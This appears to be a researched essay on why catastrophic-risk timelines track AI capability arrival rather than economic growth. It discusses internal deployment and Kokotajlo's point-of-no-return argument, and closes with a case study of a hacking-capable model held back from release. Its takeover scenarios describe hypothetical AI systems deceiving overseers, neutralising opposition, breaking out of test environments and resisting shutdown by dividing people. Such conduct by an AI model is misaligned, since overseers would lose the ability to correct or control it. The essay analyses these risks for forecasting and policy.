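# Why catastrophic-risk timelines track the arrival of AI capabilities more than their economic impact

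## The stages between an AI capability and its effect on the economy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. An economist may want to know when AI will speed up growth, while someone who works on catastrophic risk wants to know when an AI system could help to kill a great many people or escape its developers' control. An AI capable enough to be very dangerous ought to be capable enough to affect growth too, but the effect appears in growth figures only after many firms have bought the technology, worked out how to use it and reorganized their staff around it. Harm may need only one user, which is the reason for the claim that timelines for catastrophic risk track the arrival of AI capabilities more closely than they track AI's economic impact.

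### From the training run to the growth figures

A hypothetical example shows where the delays come from. A company trains a general-purpose AI model that turns out to be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. An intruder can use that code to read a bank's records or shut down a hospital's computers.

*Capability arrival* is the date when some AI system can first do a given thing, regardless of who has access to it. If a model finishes training in January, that is the date of capability arrival, even though only a few engineers can run the model and outsiders can observe nothing of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main part of training as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, during which some abilities emerge that the developers did not foresee. The company itself may not know what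 the model can do until someone runs the right test. Some abilities also appear only once engineers give a model better tools or more computing time per task, so even insiders may have to date a capability arrival in hindsight.

In February the company's programmers start using the model to check their own code and to help build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) records other definitions that allow access for a few outside experts invited by the company. These few users can have a more powerful version of the model than any customer will ever get. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and note that an internal system may also have permission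 to change experimental code or launch training runs.

Outsiders see very little of how companies use AI models internally. An internal system doesn't generate the user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does, and regulators learn only what the company decides to tell them. To help fill this gap, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models.

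A company decides how long a model stays at this stage, and can keep it internal for its whole life. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside their companies before release. The *internal-public gap* is the difference between the best model inside a company and the best model the public can use. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One interviewee said the gap could last even while a company kept releasing products, because it could keep a large model internal and sell a smaller, cheaper one trained on the large one's outputs. Others named pressures that could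 narrow the gap, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and the researchers were guessing at decisions companies had not yet made.

In April the invented company lets thirty banks and software makers use the model to fix flaws in their software before criminals find them. This stage is called *limited release*, when only a small set of chosen outside partners has access. The public can now read the company's announcement and count the security updates the partners release. But they still cannot test the model, so they have to trust the company's claims about how capable it is.

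*Public deployment* follows in September. The company either sells access over the internet or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Nobody can recall published weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove safeguards from them more easily. Independent researchers can first examine the model properly at this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the public hears about an externally deployed system's capabilities at its release or shortly afterwards. In the example, that is eight months after capability arrival, and the version the public hears about has its safeguards on.

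The next stage is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after it becomes available. A hospital that wants the model to check its computers has to fund the work, get legal approval, connect the model to twenty-year-old equipment and repair any faults it finds. Observers can track diffusion through surveys and sales. It can be quick. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, compared with 30% the previous December. Diffusion is also very uneven, with more than half of working-age people using AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10% in many poorer countries.

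*Economic impact* means a measurable change in output, productivity, employment or growth that AI has caused. Some years later, the invented model might have made security audits cheaper and reduced the number of working days lost to break-ins. Diffusion can happen well before economic impact. Most of the workplace experiments reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found productivity gains of 15–30% on particular tasks, yet national studies in the United States and Denmark found no discernible effect on total employment.

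The *lag* between capability arrival and an effect therefore depends on the effect. A thief who copied the weights in January could attack a hospital in February. A dishonest employee could do the same without stealing anything, and after September so could any paying customer, if the safeguards failed. The hospital, which wants the model to protect itself, might get it two years later. The stages also don't always come in this order. A company that publishes its weights as soon as training ends goes straight from capability arrival to public deployment.

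### Transformative AI and the two takeoffs

Some of the best-known forecasts seem at first to ignore these stages, because they forecast "transformative AI", which is defined by its effect on the economy. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra set out to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Interviewed by Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as software with as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution. For forecasting, this means that the economy doubles ten times as fast, every two and a half years instead of about every 25, which raises annual growth from roughly 2.8% to 32%. Cotra deliberately chose an economic definition to avoid arguments about whether a program has feelings, or whether one program or many would do the work, though it leaves open what transformative AI would look like.

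The definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also assumes that the software is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". A model that sits unused in one company's data centre, while the world economy still grows at 3% a year, is therefore already transformative if it would cause the tenfold acceleration once everyone who could profit from it adopted it. Cotra defined a capability and measured it by the economic growth it could cause.

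In practice, Cotra forecasts an even earlier stage. Her method estimates when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative if copies of it ran everywhere, and uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. Cotra told Filan that the true date might be earlier, because several specialised models might do the job together, or later, because suitable training data might be lacking. Neither correction concerns how fast firms adopt AI. Because the economic effect depends on copies of the model running everywhere, a forecast of transformative AI in 2040 is not a forecast of 32% growth in 2040. For the same reason, today's ordinary growth figures do not rule out that transformative AI is close.

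Tom Davidson explicitly separated the two ideas in a later report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how fast AI would improve as it approached human level. *Capabilities takeoff* is growth in what AI could do, which Davidson measures by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could readily automate. *Impact takeoff* is growth in what AI changes in practice, such as the share of tasks that organisations have handed over to it. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made this one of their priorities. Automating tasks, rather than just performing them, also requires AI developers to have enough computing power to run all the copies that would replace the people now doing the work.

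Davidson measured takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so AI at that point could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion, each year. It might actually be adding very little. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by growth rates instead, for example by the years between 5% and 30% annual growth. Growth would be easy to observe, but bottlenecks could hold output back while capabilities grew very rapidly. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks if AI systems did what people wanted. If they did not, Davidson expected impact to come faster than capabilities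 grew, because AI systems that set out to seize power would not wait for people to decide to deploy them.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson designed a measure of danger, though. Finding software flaws accounted for a tiny share of what the world paid for cognitive work in 2020, so the hypothetical model would barely change Davidson's percentage, even though it could do enormous damage. Davidson similarly concedes in the Open Philanthropy report that the framework cannot predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, although such milestones plausibly accompany others that it can predict.

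### What counts as a catastrophe

*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system's help. A gang that used the invented model to shut down hospitals for ransom would be a case of it. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The same model, at work on some task inside the company, might break out of its test environment and copy itself onto computers elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher bar, systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Misuse has to wait until somebody with bad intentions gets access. Loss of control could begin in February, before the company has a single customer. (There is also a "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control drains away, and that plainly does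 wait for diffusion.)

A California law in force, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines *catastrophic risk* numerically. It was enacted in September 2025, and its full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of its developer's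 or user's control. Read strictly, this definition seems to exclude the gang in the example if its members direct the attack themselves.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a model can pose such a risk even if outsiders never get access to it. The law uses "deploy" only for giving outsiders access, and "internal use" for what Kwon and Casper call "internal deployment". California is still working out how to apply the law, a task that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined a year after the law passed.

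The claim about timelines depends on how large a catastrophe has to be. California's threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage is far below human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A billion dollars is 0.001% of a $100 trillion world economy, so AI could cause several catastrophes of that size without a visible effect on growth figures. Taking over the world would be harder and would probably require a wide range of abilities, many of them very valuable to ordinary businesses. That makes it much less clear whether AI could take over before it had a large effect on the economy.

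### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that *a catastrophe can come before AI has had much economic impact*. One plausible route, such as the stolen model, is enough to establish this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developing a model and using it internally can already endanger the public, so companies should test it before they use it widely themselves. Kokotajlo argues that the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, can also come before much economic impact. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that every dangerous ability stays harmless until the economy has absorbed AI, which looks hopeless for catastrophes of the Californian size.

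A stronger claim is that catastrophe would probably come first. For that to happen, harmful capabilities would have to emerge and cause a catastrophe before profitable ones emerge and show up in growth figures. Slow diffusion makes this more likely, and *AI as Normal Technology* describes slow economic change alongside faster misuse. But companies train their models for profitable work and try to keep them from doing harm, which gives profitable capabilities a head start. Partly for that reason, Davidson estimated only about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy by the time AI able to disempower humanity appeared, and called the number especially shaky. That estimate concerns AI takeover, so someone could accept it and still expect a catastrophic cyberattack to precede economic impact.

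The *International AI Safety Report 2026* casts doubt on the strongest version of the claim, that the date of the capability alone fixes the date of the danger and a planner could ignore every later stage. The report names three conditions for loss of control: a sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Misuse likewise needs a person with a motive and a way in. Two companies could, for example, finish the same model for finding software flaws on the same day in January. One guards the weights and spends the spring helping software makers with their repairs. The other posts the weights online that evening. The capability arrives on the same day in both cases, but hospitals are in far more danger from the second.

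## A 2020 argument that AI takeover could come before faster growth

In 2020, many AI forecasters used world economic growth as their yardstick. Some argued that transformative AI had to be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world output. Others argued that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see almost a 50% chance of 8% world economic growth by 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then doing research at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejected both arguments in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020).

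The essay is about AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher and Kokotajlo's main opponent in this dispute, defined the term in a lecture that Wells quotes in *Driverless* (2026). In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

A forecast of the day AI takes control would be of little use to someone who wants to prevent it. Suppose an AI system persuades a government in March to accept a defective safety method, and takes control two years later. The work to prevent this had to happen before March. Kokotajlo therefore forecasts the point of no return. It could fall on the day a dangerous system is deployed or finishes training, or years earlier if weaker systems have already left people unable to change the outcome. He expects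 people to lose influence gradually, so the "point" is a period of time.

### Two effects, each with its own delay

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI. He considers other things that could speed up the world economy within about twenty years, such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing, and thinks none of them is likely to. Extending the growth curve to forecast AI is therefore like extending a temperature curve to forecast how much fossil fuel people will burn. AI would also cause the point of no return, but the abilities that cause it may differ from the ones that speed up growth, and each set of abilities has its own delay before it takes effect. Anyone who expects both events at about the same date has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

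The argument fits into one inequality. Harm, here the point of no return, comes before faster growth if

*date of the harmful capability + its lag < date of the growth capability + its lag*

In an example with invented numbers, AI systems able to speed up the world economy arrive at the start of 2027, but firms need five years to put them to work, so growth accelerates at the start of 2032. A system able to bring about the point of no return arrives at the start of 2029 and takes six months to do so. The point of no return therefore comes in mid-2029, two and a half years before growth accelerates, even though the growth capability arrived first. It would still come before the growth if the harmful capability arrived at any time before the middle of 2031.

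Nobody knows any of these four numbers, so the gap between the two events is also uncertain. If faster growth arrives an average of two years after harm, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years, harm comes first about 75% of the time. In the other quarter of cases, growth accelerates first and could serve as a warning. Even a forecaster who expects harm to arrive an average of two years after faster growth, with the same spread, should allow about a 25% chance that harm comes first.

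The two dates can be closely correlated even if their order is uncertain. If each date has a standard deviation of five years and the correlation between them is 0.82, the gap between them still has a standard deviation of three years. Learning that growth will come a decade later than expected would then be good evidence that the danger is further off too, but very little evidence about which comes first.

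In his original essay, Kokotajlo claims only that the order is uncertain. The point of no return could come years before growth accelerates or years after, and he says that people should not be confident either way. In a later review of the essay, he writes that the point of no return will probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. The inequality can't support that "probably", because it allows either order. Supporting it requires reasons to think that the harmful capability is easier to build or that its lag is shorter.

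### How a takeover could outrun the economy

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios suggest why takeover could come before faster growth. One reason is that takeover may need fewer skills. An AI system that could win a war or run a political faction would need to be good at strategy and at dealing with people, while an economy also needs the skills of nurses, plumbers and lorry drivers. Researchers have often guessed wrong about which skills would be hard for AI, so AI might acquire the political ones early.

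A related reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AI systems and get cheaper later. Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs $1 million a day to run and comes to control some political faction from behind the scenes. A government or a large company could pay the $365 million a year. To replace an accountant, however, the system would have to cost less than the accountant. It would surely find some buyers even at the higher price, perhaps investment funds or drug companies, but a handful of rich customers would not produce what Kokotajlo calls "acceleration", a rise in world growth to about 9% a year or more.

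Growth may also take longer to follow from AI capabilities than a takeover would. Companies have to design and test products and robots, build factories, and then compete with established firms that paid for their own factories long ago. By comparison, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, though Kokotajlo admits that many wars last longer. An AI system that needed its own factories before it could take over would face some of the same delays. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett adds evidence from economists' research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the dynamo and the computer. Adopting them requires costly restructuring and may even reduce output at first.

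Governments could lengthen the lag further. Kokotajlo later added a suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for two decades, that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until some system is powerful enough to get around the regulators. An AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if approval still takes years. Superpowers in a new cold war might also keep most of their best AI research off the market, and growth would stay ordinary because nobody could buy the technology that would raise it.

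Kokotajlo's minimum requirement for takeover is what he calls neutralising the opposition. An AI system with harmful goals does not need an army if it can get others to ignore the people who would stop it, because its position then improves with time. In 2020 he described those people as a tiny group of researchers who write blog posts. The system would only have to support the officials who already thought its safety method was good enough and its critics were paranoid.

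That part of the essay is now dated. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and warns about takeover in public lectures, so the opposition is larger and better placed than it was. But an AI system might not have to persuade its opponents. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether the AI system, a government abusing it or a technology company was causing the trouble. Dividing people in this way would still be much quicker than rebuilding the world's industries.

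Destruction may be even easier than takeover. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe and that none could accelerate world growth. "Dozens" looks high, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and experts disagree about whether even a full nuclear war would end civilisation. Still, causing a catastrophe is easier than accelerating world growth. If AI gave more people comparable tools, somebody could use them by accident or on purpose long before firms had finished adopting AI.

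People could bring about the point of no return with weaker AI too. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a company or government project dismisses the risk and uses its latest systems to win the argument. In another, persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that nobody can agree on safety measures. In a third, AI speeds up research so much that some later tool has already brought about the point of no return by the time the first new tools have raised growth above 3%.

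Kokotajlo assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, and several overlap. A longer list makes it more likely that at least one is right, as he says, but a critic could write an equally long list of ways for growth to come first.

### Takeoff measured by growth

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a 2018 definition quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

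Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one. Before anyone builds an AI system that could double the economy in a year, somebody should be able to build a less capable one that is still very powerful, and people would pay a great deal for it. He uses economic output as a proxy for AI's other effects, including military ones. If he is right, AI will have already transformed the world by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, and governments will have had years of obvious warning.

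Christiano's view has some historical support. AI Impacts looked for cases where world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are largely guesswork, but every acceleration in growth since then has been gradual.

The trouble, according to Kokotajlo, is that the growth curve is not what people care about when they ask how fast takeoff will be. They want to know what the years before the point of no return will be like. He lists five conditions that would make a takeoff slow in this more useful sense:

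- smaller failures come first, and people can learn from them;
- the important AI systems differ from one another, instead of being copies of one model;
- many people are alarmed about the risk;
- several projects are near the front, so no single one dominates;
- the world is already visibly strange, with important events following quickly on each other.

He then gives two scenarios in which economic growth doesn't track these conditions. In one, profitable AI systems spread for years, accidents happen and everybody worries, but new products take several years to show up in world output. A deceptive and much more capable AI system appears, neutralises its opposition quickly and causes the point of no return before growth has risen. Research then accelerates, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's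 test, even though people had years of warning.

In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds one enormous AI system of human-level ability. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, handles objects poorly and predicts people very well. It soon neutralises its opposition, and the point of no return passes with little warning. But the economy changes only gradually, because the system is too expensive for ordinary work and still operates under restrictions. World output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

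Later writers found other ways the growth test can mislead. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the rest stays at $100 trillion a year, while the AI part starts at $200 billion and grows tenfold every year. Total output rises by less than 2% in the first year, 18% in the second and 150% in the third. Output therefore more than doubles in the third year without having doubled over the previous four years, even though AI has grown at a constant rate throughout. The example requires extremely fast growth in the AI part. If that part only doubled each year, total output would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

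*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that if regulation keeps AI out of housing and medicine, very capable AI tools could exist for years without making people much richer, and a test based on GDP growth would miss them. The post notes that GDP did not record computers replacing typists either, and raises the question of which measure would have.

### European conquest before 1700

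Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. By 1700 it was also fairly clear whose culture and values would come to dominate the world, which nobody could have said in the year 1000, and people outside Europe could do little to change it.

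This overstates Europe's position in 1700. The Mughal emperors ruled nearly all of India and the Qing dynasty ruled China, and European traders held little more than a few ports in either country. Indigenous peoples still controlled much of the interior of the Americas. The outcome may have been settled anyway, but if historians can't date this point of no return to within a century or two, people at the time had even less chance of doing so.

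Christiano objected to the economic half of the precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously. Growth was already unusual before 1700, especially in the countries that did the conquering, so an attentive observer would have had some warning. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth doubled over the same period, from about 0.09% to 0.18%. Christiano suggested that in a faster, modern version, US output might double in 15 years and then again in seven, with life becoming visibly strange during those seven years.

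Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was about the first time an observer could have been sure that growth had changed, and that the point of no return had already passed. But he agreed that the growth of the most advanced country is a better measure than world growth, and that the precedent supports his argument less than he had thought. The essay itself warns against relying on the precedent because it is hard to say what in the age of sail would correspond to an AI system that escapes its makers' control. The conquests show that a group with a moderate advantage can gain power over others while world output barely changes, but not how often this happens.

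### Objections and the value of AI companies

In a version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo answers three objections. One is that growth is concrete and easy to measure, while the point of no return is neither. He replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and that there are better substitutes than growth. This is convincing as a reply about definitions, but a government that wants to know when to act needs something it can observe, and nobody will be able to observe the point of no return, perhaps not even after it has passed.

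Researchers have since proposed other measures. The economist Korinek lists early symptoms of takeoff, such as money, chips, talent and energy flowing into the AI sector, and measures that sector's output separately from the rest of the economy. Davidson instead measures capabilities, and in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI reaches human level this century, it would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year. At that speed, annual growth figures would come too late to help.

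Another objection is that profitable uses of AI should appear before the point of no return, so their absence would be evidence that the danger is far off. Forecasters could perhaps watch the market value of AI companies instead of world output. Kokotajlo largely accepts this and calls company value a "significantly better proxy".

Revenue figures support his argument. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the annual revenue of the AI company Anthropic rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. This growth showed that AI was becoming useful very quickly, but it was too small to notice in world output, because $10 billion is one ten-thousandth of a $100 trillion economy.

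Late in 2026, AI capabilities advanced faster while financial indicators weakened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate by METR that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and, within a few weeks of it in November, a fall in share prices so steep that President Trump intervened to reinstate the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

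Share prices depend on interest rates, competition and the cost of data centres as well as on what AI can do. They also don't reflect the chance of an AI takeover, the possibility that matters most here, because no investor could collect on a bet that it will happen. And a model that a company keeps to itself earns nothing directly. Company values are still a useful guide over several years, and a much better one than GDP, but a planner would have been wrong to relax in November 2026 because the market had fallen.

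Kokotajlo has the most trouble with the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so growth should speed up somewhat before AI can take over. He replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human work, say 30% of tasks, and that by then AI may well have mastered enough of them to make at least one kind of takeover possible. That depends on how many skills a takeover needs. If AI has a 30% chance of having each skill, independently of the others, the chance that it has all the skills it needs is nearly 3% for a takeover that requires three and about six in a million for one that requires ten. The true figures would be higher, because skills are not independent (a model that plans well in business probably plans well in politics) and there may be many different routes to takeover. Still, the reply works only if takeover needs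 few skills or closely related ones, and Kokotajlo says only that this doesn't seem crazy.

### The dispute in 2026

Christiano was not persuaded when he and Kokotajlo discussed the essay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's main reason was that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy a system widely and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system exists. In terms of the inequality, Christiano thinks the lag for growth will shrink. Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth fits that view, although revenue can rise very quickly for years before world economic growth approaches 9%.

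Christiano's own forecasts have since become much harder to reconcile with growth coming first. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover within that year at closer to 10% than to 1%. World output has been growing by about 3% a year. To double over the four years ending in November 2027, it would have to grow by about 83% in the final year. Even 9% growth would be a shock. A takeover within the year would therefore almost certainly come before any marked acceleration, the order Kokotajlo described in 2020. Christiano could still expect growth to come first if superintelligence takes longer.

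Forecasters who choose different milestones can also sound further apart than they are. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier debate about when US growth would exceed 5% a year, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2055 to 2060. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's views probably changed between the two debates, and his median for full automation is now 2040. But a planner who had treated his date for faster growth as the date of danger would have prepared for the 2050s. Erdil and Kokotajlo now agree that society needs a plan in case such an explosion happens within three years.

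## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking capability held back from public release

Kokotajlo's argument about takeover and growth depends on two dates and two lags, all unknown in 2020. For computer hacking, a smaller harm than takeover, the date of the capability and much of its lag are now fairly clear. Early in 2026, Anthropic had a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could do much of the work of a skilled hacker, and the company withheld it from public release.

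To break into a computer through its software, an attacker must be able to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's developers don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

### Fifteen weeks from internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited it to selected partners. On 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using the early version, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes its safeguards, which pass some requests to a weaker model.

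Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so limited release probably began in March. The capability's arrival is harder to date, because Anthropic kept training the model after February. The research group Epoch AI compared public test results in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the version partners received in April was much stronger than an early one. Some of the skill that Anthropic announced in April may have arrived only in March.

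Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company said it withheld the model because the skills that help defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model and perhaps causing severe harm. Claude Fable 5 came out 18 days later, perhaps because the safeguards had improved quickly or because rivals' models had by then reduced how much a release would add to the danger.

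### What the model could do in tests

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of them, and wrote many working exploits, without human guidance. One of the examples Anthropic chose to publish was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

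Tests with fixed scoring allow a fairer comparison with earlier models. In CyberGym, a model is given a description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of 1,507 flaws on the first try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It also solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, on all ten tries at each, so Cybench is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

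The difference was greatest in exploitation. Anthropic tested this with flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. In earlier work with the same flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. But a success in the test fell short of a real break-in, because the test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which stops a compromised browser from reaching the rest of the computer.

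The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

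However, the model could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial network. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Other outside testers found that it could not discover any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. AISI's ranges are also easier than many real networks, because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

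In May, about a month after Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version with the same name had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Anyone reassured by a failed test therefore needs to repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

### How far ahead of the trend it was

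Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected exploits of this quality in about November 2026, and defences timed for then would have been seven months late. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then beat that trend too.

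Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better than earlier models at the other skill, finding flaws. The number of severe flaws published by 21 large software organisations was 142% higher in April than in 2025, and 262% higher in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder than before, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

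Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Neither case settles whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because new flaws were unusually hard to find in curl and Mozilla may have searched more. Epoch AI's best guess was that earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

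That makes the model less novel but hardly less dangerous. If older models could already find flaws cheaply, attackers lacked the ability to exploit them, and Epoch AI found that the model's clear jump was in exploitation.

Hacking skill also seems to need little special training. The Decoder reports AISI's view that it increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. Companies pursue that progress because customers pay for it. Because the same training produced both profitable and harmful capabilities, the profitable ones had little or no head start in this case.

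### Project Glasswing and the slow work of repair

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

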